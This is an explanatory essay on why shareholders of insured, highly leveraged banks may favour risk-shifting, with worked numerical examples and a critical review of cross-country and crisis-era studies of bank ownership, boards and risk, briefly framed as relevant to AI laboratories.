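# Shareholder power and bank risk-taking before 2008, and what it implies for AI laboratories

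## Why shareholders may want a bank to take more risk

Corporate governance is the rules and arrangements that determine who controls a company, including which decisions shareholders vote on, who sits on the board, and how the board pays and dismisses managers. Economists have generally seen stronger shareholder control as an improvement, because unsupervised managers may spend the owners' money badly and still keep their jobs. The case is harder for banks. Several studies report that banks whose shareholders had more power, or whose chief executives held more shares, took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 or lost more during it. The question now also applies to companies building advanced AI, because some people hope that investors will restrain them, although their worst failures would mostly harm people who own no part of them.

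The theory behind the bank studies is three decades older than the crisis. It starts from how a bank raises money and who pays when it fails.

### The crisis in outline

American house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell. Banks in the United States and Europe held large amounts of mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, and many of the mortgage borrowers had weak credit histories. The banks had bought these assets largely with borrowed money, some of which lenders could withdraw at short notice. In August 2007, lenders began withdrawing it. In March 2008, JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to 85 billion dollars, and later that month regulators closed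 Washington Mutual, a savings bank with roughly 300 billion dollars in assets.

In October 2008 Congress authorised the Treasury to spend up to 700 billion dollars on stabilising the financial system. The Treasury used part of the money to buy preferred shares in several hundred banks, beginning with nine of the largest. Preferred shares pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares. These rescues protected depositors and most other creditors, but ordinary shareholders fared much worse. Those of Lehman and Washington Mutual lost nearly everything, and those of many surviving banks lost a large part of their investment. *Corporate Governance*, Laeven's review of research on bank governance, puts the cost of rescues to taxpayers at up to 40.7 per cent of annual national output, in Ireland, and at about 13 per cent on average across 147 banking crises since the 1970s.

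### Limited liability and the option to walk away

A bank's assets are mainly loans and securities. The bank funds them mostly with debt, above all deposits, which it must repay in full. The rest of the funding is equity, the shareholders' own stake, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Laeven gives the leverage ratio of a typical bank as about 10, meaning that each dollar of equity supports about ten dollars of assets, far more than at most non-financial firms.

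Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that this moves risk from shareholders to creditors rather than removing it. They imagined an entrepreneur who puts 10,000 dollars into a firm and asks to borrow 100 million. They argued that no creditor would agree, because the entrepreneur would then favour projects with a very small chance of an enormous payoff. He would keep most of the gain if the project succeeded, while creditors would bear most of the loss if it failed. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money while being liable for only a small stake.

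Shareholders in an indebted firm hold something close to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. When the debt falls due, they can pay the creditors and keep the firm, or leave it to the creditors. If A is the value of the firm's assets on that day and D is the debt, shareholders receive A − D when A exceeds D, and otherwise nothing. If the spread of possible values of A widens while the average stays the same, the shareholders' claim becomes more valuable, because they receive more in the good outcomes and still cannot receive less than zero in the bad ones.

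In *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, Galai and Masulis (1976) combined this option model with the standard model of share prices and showed that an unexpected change in a firm's assets can affect its shareholders and creditors differently. Owners who borrow and then swap safe assets for risky ones can therefore gain at their creditors' expense. This is usually called risk-shifting, which means taking risks whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall partly on creditors, insurers or taxpayers.

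### A bank with two plans

A hypothetical bank has 100 in assets, funded by 92 in insured deposits and 8 in equity. Interest is zero, and the owners care only about their average payoff. The bank can choose a safe plan that leaves it with 102 in assets for certain, or a risky plan that leaves it with either 116 or 84, each equally likely.

| Plan and outcome | Assets at the end | Owners receive | Deposit insurer pays |
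|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 102 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky plan, good outcome | 116 | 24 | 0 |
| Risky plan, bad outcome | 84 | 0 | 8 |
| Risky plan, average | 100 | 12 | 4 |

Owners expect 10 from the safe plan and 12 from the risky one, so they prefer the risky one, even though its average result is lower, at 100 rather than 102. Under the risky plan, the insurer expects to lose 4. Owners gain 2 of that, and the other 2 is lost because the risky plan produces less on average. Jensen and Meckling derived the general rule. The owners' gain from switching to a riskier project equals the loss they impose on creditors minus the fall in the value of the whole firm, here 4 − 2 = 2. Owners can therefore profit from a project that makes the firm worth less, as long as creditors lose more than the firm does.

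In an ordinary company, lenders anticipate this and charge for it. Suppose there is no insurance and lenders know that the owners will choose the risky plan once they have the money. Lenders asked for 92 would then demand a promise of 100, since they would receive 100 half the time and 84 the other half, an average of 92. The owners would get 16 or nothing, an average of 8. If they could have committed to the safe plan, they would have borrowed the 92 for a promise of 92 and kept 10. Because the owners bear this loss of 2, they have good reason to accept loan terms that restrict what they may do. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such terms could ever protect lenders fully, because they would have to cover most of the firm's operations, but the higher cost of borrowing still gives owners some reason to limit risk.

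Insured depositors have no reason to charge the bank for risk or to monitor it. They are also numerous, and most of them know little about banking. The insurer bears the risk in their place, and its guarantee is itself an option. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, described deposit insurance as a put option, which is a right to sell. When the bank's assets fall below its debts, the owners can in effect sell the assets to the insurer for the amount the bank owes. The insurer then loses D − A; otherwise it pays nothing. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, had already valued the guarantee with Black-Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options.

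A fair premium in the example would be 4 for the risky plan and zero for the safe one. After paying it, the owners would be left with 8 from the risky plan and 10 from the safe one, so they would choose the safe plan. But when McCulloch wrote, American banks all paid a fixed premium and were subject to rules meant to keep them fairly safe. If the premium does not vary with risk, the owners keep their gain from choosing the risky plan.

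A government guarantee can have this effect even if it is unwritten. Australian law in the early 1990s did not insure deposits at private banks, but investors almost certainly believed that the state would protect depositors, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Decade of Australian Banking Risk*. That belief let the banks borrow at close to the risk-free rate, and the saving raised the value of their shares. The safety net therefore includes expected government rescues as well as deposit insurance. Banks can also exploit it faster than most firms could. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write on policy, says that one reason for bank risk-taking is that banks can easily make their assets riskier, quickly and without outsiders noticing.

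### What holds owners back

If the same bank has 30 in equity and 70 in deposits, the safe plan leaves owners with 32. The risky plan leaves them with 46 or 14, an average of 30, because even the bad outcome of 84 covers the deposits and the insurer bears no loss. Owners therefore prefer the safe plan. With these two plans, they prefer to gamble only when equity is below 12. This is why regulators require banks to hold capital, the regulatory term for a bank's equity and similar loss-absorbing funds. McCulloch explained that the more capital a bank has, the larger the share of any loss that falls on its stockholders.

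Owners will not build the thicker equity cushion on their own, because the insurer's subsidy is worth most to owners who have invested least. They expect a profit of 4 if they invest 8 and get 12 back, but a profit of only 2 if they invest 30 and get 32 back.

Owners also have a reason to avoid risk, because they lose the bank's future profits if it fails. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines franchise value as the present value of the profits that a firm can expect to earn as a going concern. It may come from efficiency, limited competition, or lending relationships that a rival could not easily copy. Suppose franchise value is F in the example with 8 in equity. The safe plan is then worth 10 + F to owners. The risky plan is worth 12 + F/2, because the bank survives only half the time. If F is larger than 4, owners prefer the safe plan even though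 the insurer would pay for the failure.

Franchise value may explain why American deposit insurance, which dates from the 1930s, seemed to work well for most of fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s, although it gave owners the same incentive all along. Keeley (1990) proposed that growing competition had cut the value of bank charters, the licences to operate, and that banks with less to lose then bought riskier assets and held less capital. His working paper, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (Keeley 1988), describes a test of this idea on 85 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. *Banks with Something to Lose* found that from 1986 to 1994, banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their portfolios. This pattern could have another explanation, since careful management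 might itself make a bank more valuable. Later research on the link has also produced mixed results.

Franchise value does little to restrain a bank already in trouble. If the owners expect the bank to close anyway, its future profits are worth little to them, and they have almost nothing to lose from a gamble that might save it.

### Why managers may be more cautious

Shareholders do not usually run the bank, and the managers who do may want less risk than the shareholders. A diversified owner has only a small part of their wealth in any one bank and can more easily bear its failure, but a manager cannot spread a career across many firms. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers whose skills suit one particular firm, or who would struggle to find another job, have some incentive to avoid bankruptcy even where more risk would serve the owners. Laeven and Levine (2008) start from this conflict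 in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, their study of banks around the world. They add that managers also lose private benefits of control, such as the status and perks of running the firm, if it fails.

Suppose the bank in the example has a manager who owns 1 per cent of its shares and would lose a job worth 0.5 if it failed. The risky plan raises the average value of the manager's shares from 0.10 to 0.12, a gain of 0.02. It also carries an even chance of losing the job, an average loss of 0.25. Because the loss is larger than the gain, the manager will resist the plan that the owners want.

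Giving managers more shares makes them think like owners, but it also ties more of their wealth to a single bank. A Federal Reserve Board paper notes that managers with large stakes may prefer less risk, to protect their savings and their jobs, and that diversified outside shareholders may respond with pay schemes that reward risk, particularly where a safety net subsidises it. Theory alone cannot show which effect is stronger. Options encourage risk more clearly than shares do, because an option pays nothing in a bad year, however bad the year is, although managers may still fear losing their jobs.

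Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) studied franchise value and the conflict between owners and managers in a single model, because cautious managers may offset the owners' taste for risk. Both franchise value and ownership structure affected risk, but ownership structure was significantly related to risk only at banks with low franchise value, where in theory owners and managers disagree most.

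### What the theory predicts

Most of the bank studies examine the prediction that risk rises with shareholders' power over managers. That power can come from one large owner or from shareholder-friendly governance, meaning rules and board arrangements, such as independent directors and few takeover defences, that make managers responsive to shareholders. When ownership is spread across many shareholders and the board is hard to replace, managers can follow their own more cautious preferences.

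The theory also implies that shareholder power should matter more where the safety net is generous, equity is low and franchise value is low, and less where owners must pay for losses beyond their investment, as some bankers once had to. These differences make the theory easier to test against rival explanations. If a study found the same effect at banks with ample capital and no prospect of rescue, that would be evidence of something other than risk-shifting, such as powerful shareholders preferring fast growth. The prediction for chief executives is looser, for the reasons just given. More options should go with more risk, but more shares could go with more or less risk.

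### Risk, losses and excess

A study can measure the risk a bank took before the crisis or the losses it suffered during it. Large losses are some evidence of earlier risk, but weaker evidence than a direct measure, because losses also depend on luck. A bank on the risky plan ends with 116 half the time, and anyone who judged it by that outcome would call it well run. A bank can also lose heavily on an investment that looked sound when it was made. And the crisis of 2007 to 2009 was a single episode in which certain assets did badly, above all those tied to housing, so a bank that had gambled just as hard on something else might have come through with little damage.

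Whether the risk is excessive for society is a separate question. In the example it was, because the risky plan was worth 2 less on average than the safe plan. If its good outcome were 122 instead of 116, its average would rise to 103, which is 1 more than the safe plan's. Owners would still push part of the loss onto the insurer, but the plan they favour would be more productive, and a cautious manager who blocked it would do harm. Laeven and Levine cite research on non-financial firms in which managers with large private benefits of control invested too conservatively, and they state that their own framework does not consider how much risk would be best.

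Now suppose that a failure would also cost people outside the bank 10, including firms that lose their credit and workers who lose their jobs. The improved risky plan then costs them 5 on average, which makes it worse overall than the safe plan again, by 4. The owners' calculation doesn't change, because these losses fall on others. Losses to people who neither own the firm nor have contracts with it are called external harm. Capital and franchise value give owners more of their own to lose, but don't make them count external harm.

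Part of the external harm from a bank failure falls on other banks. Systemic risk is the risk that one bank's distress adds to the distress of the whole financial system, and it can grow even while each bank seems stable. Laeven observes that before the crisis the share prices of major US financial institutions had been getting less volatile but more correlated with one another. The rising correlation meant a greater chance that they would all fall together.

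### The measures that the studies use

Under the risky plan, the bank's return on assets (its profit as a percentage of assets) is either +16 or −16 per cent. The average is zero, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average, is 16 percentage points.

The z-score counts how many standard deviations a bank's return on assets must fall below its expected value to wipe out the equity. A higher score means a safer bank. Laeven and Levine give the formula as

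z = (ROA + CAR) / σ(ROA)

where ROA is the average return on assets, CAR is equity as a share of assets, and σ(ROA) is the standard deviation of the return. For the bank with 8 in equity the risky plan gives (0 + 8)/16 = 0.5. With 30 in equity the same plan gives about 1.9. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of the score, so that a few extremely safe banks do not dominate the results; on that scale, a doubling of the score always adds about 0.69.

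The z-score can miss risks that mattered in 2007 because researchers compute it from past accounts. A bank that has made many bad loans can report smooth profits until borrowers stop paying. To turn the score into a probability of failure, researchers must also assume how returns vary, usually by using the bell-shaped normal distribution. McCulloch warned in 1978 that this assumption greatly understates the chance of a large, sudden fall in the value of a bank's assets.

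Distance to default applies a similar idea to market prices. It estimates how far the value of a firm's assets exceeds its debts, again in standard deviations, with a higher figure meaning a safer firm. If a bank's assets are worth 100, its debts are 92 and the standard deviation of its asset value is 4, the distance is roughly 2. Analysts can't observe the market value of a bank's assets directly, so they infer it from the share price by treating the bank's equity as a call option on its assets. Market prices react faster than accounts do, but they also include the value of any rescue that investors expect. The Australian study treated this as a distortion to filter out before using share prices to judge a bank's health.

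Most of the studies then use regression to estimate how such a measure varies with governance, holding other recorded differences between banks fixed. The regression coefficient is the estimated difference in the risk measure for each one-unit difference in the governance variable. If the coefficient for the z-score on the percentage of shares held by the largest owner were −0.02, banks whose largest owner held ten percentage points more would have z-scores 0.2 lower on average, other things equal.

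An estimate like this could arise by chance, particularly in a small sample. Researchers call a result statistically significant if an estimate at least as far from zero would rarely appear when there is no true relationship. The usual threshold is less than 5 times in 100. A significant effect may still be too small to matter, and a result may fall short of significance because the sample has too few banks. Significance also does not show what caused what. Large investors may have pushed banks to take more risk, or they may have bought shares in banks that were already risky.

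## Large owners and bank risk in 48 countries

Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, compared American banks controlled by stockholders with those controlled by managers. They expected the stockholder-controlled banks to take more risk, and the gap to widen with deregulation. From 1979 to 1982, a period of relative deregulation, stockholder-controlled banks did take significantly more risk. The paper counted a bank as manager-controlled if its managers owned few shares, so the result concerns managers' stakes as much as outside owners.

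Later American studies found a more complicated relationship between managers' shareholdings and risk. Gorton and Rosen (1995) found that it changed direction as the holdings grew. In their explanation, which is almost the opposite of the earlier one, stockholders in a declining industry want safe assets, and bad managers gamble to hide their poor prospects. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, followed 367 bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995 and found that managers' shareholdings affected risk only at banks with low franchise value. This result came entirely from banks whose managers held no shares, about 4 per cent of the sample. These banks took less risk than other low-franchise banks, but most of them raised their managers' holdings within a year, and their risk rose too. Among banks whose managers held some shares, the size of the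 holding made no difference. Demsetz and her co-authors concluded that most American banks soon resolve the conflict between owners and managers.

These studies covered one country, so they couldn't show whether other laws and regulations would change the result. Laeven and Levine tested this in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The figures below come from their June 2008 working paper.

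### Tracing who owns a bank

Laeven and Levine collected data on up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 48 countries, ranked by assets at the end of 2001. Their sample had at most 296 banks, and those in each country together held, on average, over 80 per cent of its banking assets. They counted a bank as having a large owner if one shareholder controlled at least 10 per cent of the votes, and as widely held if no shareholder did.

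The largest shareholder of a bank is often another company, so the researchers traced each chain of companies back to whoever ultimately controlled the votes. Suppose a family owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 50 per cent of a bank. The family controls the holding company, so it controls 50 per cent of the votes in the bank. But it receives only 60 per cent of the profits that reach the holding company, so its cash-flow rights, or its share of the bank's profits, are 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. If the family has several chains leading to the same bank, the researchers add up the rights it holds through each.

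The study's main measure of ownership was the largest owner's cash-flow rights, set at zero for a widely held bank. Cash-flow rights determine how much an owner gains when a risk pays off, and they are closely correlated with voting power. The average was 27 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. In 22 countries, no bank in the sample was widely held. The state was the largest owner of nearly a fifth of the banks. Managers held only 6 per cent of the shares on average.

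The theory is about diversified owners, but the data don't show which owners were diversified. A family with 60 per cent of a bank might have most of its fortune there and fear failure as much as any manager does. Laeven and Levine had no information on owners' other wealth, so they checked instead whether a founder or a founder's descendant sat on one of the bank's boards, and whether the relationship between ownership and risk weakened at very large stakes. Neither check changed the main result, but both are rough substitutes.

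They measured risk mainly with the z-score, which they could calculate for 288 banks from accounts for 1996 to 2001. Six years is a short period for estimating how much a bank's returns vary, and one bad year can dominate the result.

### Lower z-scores at banks with large owners

Banks whose largest owner had more cash-flow rights had lower z-scores. In the simplest regression, which also controlled for revenue growth, the coefficient on cash-flow rights was about −1.5, with the natural logarithm of the z-score as the outcome. An increase of one standard deviation in cash-flow rights (0.28) was therefore associated with a log z-score 0.42 lower. This is a sizeable difference, since the log z-score averaged about 2.8 with a standard deviation of about one.

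Subtracting 0.42 from the logarithm multiplies the score by about 0.66. A bank with a log score of 2.8 has a z-score of about 16. If the largest owner's stake were 28 percentage points larger, the predicted score would be about 11. If returns followed a normal distribution, neither bank would ever fail in practice, so the scores are more useful for ranking banks than for estimating how likely any of them is to fail.

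Much of this difference is between countries. Thai banks in the sample had an average log score of 0.46, and their largest owners held an average of 52 per cent of the cash-flow rights. The corresponding averages were 0.72 and 75 per cent for Indonesian banks, and 3.64 and 2 per cent for British banks. The years 1996 to 2001 include the Asian financial crisis, which would have hurt Thai and Indonesian banks whoever owned them.

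Laeven and Levine dealt with this by adding country fixed effects, which limit the comparison to banks in the same country. The coefficient fell by more than half, to −0.62. On this estimate, a stake 28 percentage points larger is associated with a z-score about 16 per cent lower, rather than a third lower. The estimate was significant at the 6 per cent level, just short of the usual threshold. They still call the association between banks' ownership and risk strong, which seems generous for an estimate of this size and precision.

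Other versions of the test gave results in the same direction. Leaving out each country in turn did not overturn the finding, so neither Thailand nor Indonesia alone can account for it. With many bank and country controls, the coefficient was −0.95, equivalent to a z-score about 23 per cent lower. That regression also included managers' shareholdings, which had no significant relationship with risk. Share prices were more volatile at banks with large owners. Each extra 28 points of cash-flow rights went with about 7 percentage points more annual volatility, against an average of 47 per cent.

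The most useful check measured risk from 2002 to 2004, after the date of the ownership data. In this check, the z-score was about 17 per cent lower for the same difference in cash-flow rights. The sample shrank to 192 banks, partly because some had merged or failed, and the absence of the failed banks could bias the estimate. Even so, the estimate is close to the within-country one, and a reduction of about a sixth is probably a better guide than the headline figure of a third.

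### Regulation at banks with and without large owners

Laeven and Levine mainly wanted to know whether the same regulation has different effects at different banks. They graded each country's capital rules and its limits on business other than lending, such as selling insurance or underwriting securities. They also recorded whether the country had deposit insurance. The table gives their estimates of the change in the log z-score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

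| Regulation | Widely held bank | Bank whose largest owner has half the cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | Safer by 0.3 | Riskier by 0.2 |
| Tighter limits on other business | No significant change | Riskier by 0.4 |
| Deposit insurance | No significant change | Riskier by 0.4 |

On Laeven and Levine's estimates, stricter capital rules go with more safety until the largest owner has about a third of the cash-flow rights, and with more risk beyond that. More equity makes owners more careful, but they graded the rules, not the equity that banks actually held. A bank can meet a stricter rule by selling new shares to other people, which leaves the influential owner with no more at stake. Laeven and Levine suggest that owners may also respond to a costly rule by choosing riskier assets to recover some of the lost return.

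Laeven and Levine's first draft, *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (2006), also reported that large owners increase risk, but stated that capital requirements do not affect risk. The two versions are compatible because opposite effects at two kinds of bank can cancel out in an average. In the 2008 paper, too, capital rules show almost no relationship with risk until the regression allows their effect to differ with ownership. Still, the finding about capital rules is newer and less settled than the one about large owners.

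The deposit insurance estimates fit the theory of risk-shifting best. The table's "one standard deviation" understates the contrast between countries with and without insurance, because a country either has it or does not. For a bank whose largest owner has half the cash-flow rights, the coefficients imply a z-score about 70 per cent lower in a country with insurance than in one without. Without insurance, banks with large owners were if anything slightly safer than widely held ones, although that estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. This result counts against the rival explanation that powerful owners simply prefer fast growth.

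There are two reasons for caution about the effect of insurance. First, only ten countries counted as uninsured, and one of them was Australia, where investors expected the state to protect depositors anyway. Second, Laeven and Levine counted a country as insured if its government had fully compensated depositors the last time a bank failed. A government that rescued depositors during a banking crisis would therefore move its country into the insured group, and the crisis would also lower the z-scores of its banks. Some of the apparent effect of insurance could be an effect of crises. However, Laeven and Levine reached the same results when they repeated the analysis using only the variation in regulation that could be predicted from a country's legal tradition and religious make-up.

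Shareholder-protection law also changed the relationship. They graded it with an index that in their sample ran from 0 to 5, based on rights such as voting by post and calling an extraordinary meeting. If r is a country's grade, the coefficient on the largest owner's cash-flow rights is

−2.69 + 0.59 × r

The estimate is −2.69 at a protection grade of 0 and roughly −0.9 at the average grade of about 3. At 5, the grade of the United States, Britain and Canada, it is about +0.25, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In countries with the strongest protection, a larger owner was not associated with more risk.

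Laeven and Levine argue that strong legal protection lets small shareholders influence managers, so a large owner adds little. If that were the whole explanation, widely held banks should be riskier in countries with strong protection, because their shareholders would have more power. The estimate for those banks was in that direction but was small and not statistically significant. Large owners in countries with weak protection may also take money out of their banks, for example by having them lend to the owner's other companies. They should do this most where their votes far exceed their cash-flow rights, since they then control the bank but bear little of its losses. The researchers found no relationship between that gap and risk, so neither explanation has clear support.

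In a VoxEU column, Laeven proposed that supervisors with limited resources should spend a disproportionate share of them on owner-controlled banks. He also argued that countries with very different patterns of ownership should not all apply the same rules. Comparisons among some 40 countries are limited evidence for these proposals, but giving some banks more attention is a modest step and easy to reverse.

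### Whether large owners caused the risk

Risk might affect ownership instead of the other way round. Small shareholders may find it hard to monitor a bank with complicated, risky investments, so such banks may end up with large owners. Governments may also take over banks that have failed. Because the z-scores run from 1996 to 2001 and the ownership data are for 2001, a bank that got into trouble in 1998 and then passed to the state would appear as a risky bank with a large owner. Laeven and Levine found no separate effect of state ownership, and accounting for it did not change their other results.

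They also used an instrumental variable, a variable that predicts ownership but has no other connection with a bank's risk. If it also predicts risk, ownership is the likely reason. Their main instrument was the average cash-flow rights of the largest owners at other banks in the same country. One bank's troubles should not change who owns its rivals. With this instrument the coefficient was −3.1, about twice the original estimate, which they took as a sign that the simpler regression understated the true effect.

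A less favourable reading, that country conditions explain part of the link between ownership and risk, is at least as plausible. The instrument draws mainly on differences between countries, and it works only if nothing else about a country affects both the ownership of its banks and their risk. Weak courts or a national banking crisis could affect both. The estimate halved when the researchers removed differences between countries and doubled when they relied on them, which gives some support to this reading.

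Laeven and Levine acknowledged that a national shock that changed ownership at all banks could undermine the instrument. They thought this unlikely because ownership hardly changed between 2001 and 2005, except at banks that went through events such as mergers. But those were calmer years for the countries that had been through the Asian crisis, and they provide little evidence of how ownership changed during the crisis. Their second instrument was the year a bank was founded, since older banks have had longer to spread their shares among many owners. This instrument avoids the problem of national shocks, but it accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in ownership.

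They asked readers to interpret the results "very cautiously" and described them as "initial, descriptive findings". Their better argument for the theory is that any rival explanation must account for the interactions as well as the basic relationship. The claim that risky banks attract large owners does not explain why the relationship should be stronger under deposit insurance and weaker under good shareholder law. An explanation based on bad governance and financial crises accounts for more of these differences, because many badly governed, crisis-prone countries had weak shareholder protection and had recently rescued depositors.

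The researchers also considered whether ownership and regulation might affect risk only by changing a bank's value. They estimated value and risk together, using the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets, a common measure of franchise value. The findings on large owners and regulation held. The value ratio had no significant relationship with risk in any version, so this sample gives little support to the idea that valuable banks take less risk.

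### American banks and the crisis years

All ten American banks in the sample were widely held, as were over 90 per cent of the sampled banks in the United States, Canada and Ireland. The study therefore cannot compare large American banks that had a powerful owner with those that did not. It also estimates no effect under strong shareholder law, so it provides almost no direct evidence about the American banks at the centre of the crisis. Shareholders can still influence a widely held bank through its board or its managers' pay, but the study records cash-flow rights of zero for such a bank, which does not capture that influence. The risk data also end several years before the crisis, and the study did not examine losses in 2007 or 2008.

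Joseph and Vo (2024), in *Institutional Mechanisms, Ownership and Bank Risk-taking during Crises*, studied listed commercial banks in 40 countries over periods that included the global crisis and the later euro-area crisis. Banks in which foreign companies or governments held larger stakes took less risk, although the effects were small. The quality of a country's legal and government institutions mattered more. They also cite an earlier study that found no robust effect of ownership on risk during crises. But Joseph and Vo measured who the owners were, and a foreign company or a government may want different things from a bank than a private investor does.

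### Contrary results from Europe

*Ownership structure, risk and performance in the European banking industry* (Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi, 2007) conflicts most directly with Laeven and Levine's findings. It covers 181 large banks in 15 European countries from 1999 to 2004. Banks with more concentrated ownership had better loans, less risky assets and a lower risk of insolvency, but their profits were not significantly different. The researchers controlled for differences between countries, so their result is best compared with Laeven and Levine's weaker estimate from within countries. Their sample also included mutual banks, which belong to their customers, and public-sector banks. Those banks may not respond to ownership as listed companies do, but it is not obvious why including them would reverse the result.

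Some of the disagreement may depend on who the owner is. *Ownership structure and risk in publicly held and privately owned Banks* sorts the shareholders of European commercial banks into five categories. Larger stakes held by families, individuals or other banks went with less risk, while institutional investors and non-financial companies favoured the riskiest strategies. The contrast between families and institutions fits the theory, since institutions usually spread their money more widely. It also means that the size of the largest stake is a poor measure of how much risk an owner wants. However, ownership helped to explain risk mainly at unlisted banks in the European study, and Laeven and Levine's sample consisted entirely of listed ones.

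*Corporate Governance and Bank Risk-taking* (Srivastav and Hagendorff, 2016) reviews research on bank governance and describes the evidence on risk as seemingly conflicting. That description is fair for concentrated ownership. Laeven and Levine found more risk at banks with large owners, most clearly where depositors had insurance and shareholder law was weak, but the European results give little reason to expect the same relationship everywhere.

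## Shareholder-friendly boards and bank losses in 2007 and 2008

Shareholders of a widely held bank influence it mainly through the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets executive pay and approves major plans. Two groups of researchers compared the boards of large financial firms in 2006 with the firms' share prices during the crisis. Both found that shareholders lost more at firms whose boards met the usual standards of good governance, but they explained this differently.

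### Scoring a bank's board

*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) studied banks with more than $50 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The published sample had 164 banks in 32 countries, according to *The Limits of Good Governance in the Great Recession*, a summary for managers in strategy+business. The detailed figures below come from the first version, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009), which covered 98 banks, 19 of them American, in 20 countries. That version left out firms that took few deposits, such as pure investment banks.

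The study measured each bank's performance by its share return from July 2007 to December 2008, including dividends and converted to dollars. The average return was −54 per cent. Shareholders in the best-performing quarter of banks lost 17 per cent on average, and those in the worst quarter lost 87 per cent.

Beltratti and Stulz measured how shareholder-friendly each bank's board was using data from RiskMetrics, a firm that rated companies' governance. RiskMetrics read each bank's public filings and checked whether it met a minimum standard on a long list of practices. Beltratti and Stulz combined 25 of these items into a board index, covering the independence of directors, the make-up of committees, and the board's size, transparency and working practices. A higher score means a more shareholder-friendly board. Scores ranged from 6 to 21, with an average of about 12. Beltratti and Stulz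 built similar indices for auditing, takeover defences and pay.

The board index records formal practices that American governance specialists thought important. It doesn't show whether directors stood up to the chief executive or did what shareholders wanted. Beltratti and Stulz acknowledge that a practice may help one firm and harm another, and they claim only to test whether the usual criteria were related to performance.

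### The board effect beside capital and funding

The worst-performing quarter of banks had an average board score of 13.8, compared with 10.8 for the best-performing quarter. When Beltratti and Stulz compared banks within the same country, each extra point on the board score was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower.

The table shows the change in return, in percentage points, that their estimates imply for a one-standard-deviation increase in each of four characteristics. The first column compares banks in the same country. The second also compares banks across countries, adjusting for differences in regulation and national institutions. The Tier 1 capital ratio is a bank's core regulatory capital, mainly shareholders' equity, divided by its assets weighted by risk.

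| Characteristic in 2006 | Within countries | Across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Board index | −20 | −11 |
| Tier 1 capital ratio | +14 | +9 |
| Deposits as a share of assets | +9 | +3 (not significant) |
| Share return in 2006 | −15 | −7 (significant only at the 10 per cent level) |

The board effect is as large as any of the others, but the first column overstates the typical difference between two banks in the same country. Board scores varied only about half as much among American banks as in the whole sample, so a typical difference between American boards corresponds to a difference of about 10 points in return.

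Capital, funding and past returns together explained more of the losses than governance did. A bank's country alone accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in returns. Adding the governance measures raises this to 29 per cent, while adding the balance-sheet measures and the 2006 return instead raises it to 42 per cent. Adding both sets raises it to 52 per cent. Beltratti and Stulz concluded that a bank's financial position at the end of 2006 mattered more than its governance or regulation.

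The auditing and pay indices had no significant relationship with returns, and neither did having an owner with more than 25 per cent of the shares. The board result was more robust, although it lost significance in one check that used a larger sample including smaller banks.

In the month after Lehman's bankruptcy, shares of banks with shareholder-friendly boards again did worse than those of other banks. Beltratti and Stulz used that month to test whether these boards had simply made managers admit losses sooner. If they had, investors should have been less alarmed about these banks in the panic, because the bad news was already out. Among the 41 banks with suitable data, those with higher board scores also had larger write-downs, which are reductions in the recorded value of assets. Beltratti and Stulz took this as support for the view that these banks had taken more risk. The evidence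 from the Lehman month is stronger, because prompt disclosure could also produce larger write-downs.

### Did governance fail?

Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. They use this result against a 2008 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which blamed the crisis to an important extent on weak corporate governance. On this view, boards had let traders and executives take risks that shareholders would not have wanted. If that had been the problem, banks with shareholder-friendly boards should have done better.

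They explain this without concluding that good governance is harmful. In their account, these boards pressed managers to create value for shareholders, and managers took risks that seemed likely to do so. Investors approved at the time. Shares in the quarter of banks that later performed worst rose by 33 per cent in 2006, compared with 8 per cent for the quarter that performed best. The risks then turned out far worse than expected.

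Their argument works only against the kind of poor governance in which boards neglect shareholders. A board can also govern badly by serving shareholders at the expense of creditors and taxpayers, and the result is what one would expect if many boards did that. In the slides *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Stulz therefore goes too far in concluding that poor governance cannot explain the banks' poor performance.

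It is harder to tell whether the boards made an honest mistake or exploited the safety net. Beltratti and Stulz allow for both. In a passage from the published article, quoted by strategy+business, they suggest that boards maximised shareholder wealth "perhaps by taking advantage of implicit or explicit governmental guarantees". High returns in 2006 are consistent with either explanation. In the example with two plans, switching to the risky plan immediately raises the value of the shares from 10 to 12, because investors count the insurer's subsidy. Share prices would also rise if investors wrongly believed the new plan was better for everyone.

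In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, a summary of their own article, Beltratti and Stulz report that banks in countries with formal deposit insurance had larger share-price movements unrelated to the market before the crisis, but did not perform worse during it. The larger price movements fit risk-shifting, while the performance during the crisis does not. However, formal insurance is a weak test for banks this large, because investors might expect a government to rescue them even without it.

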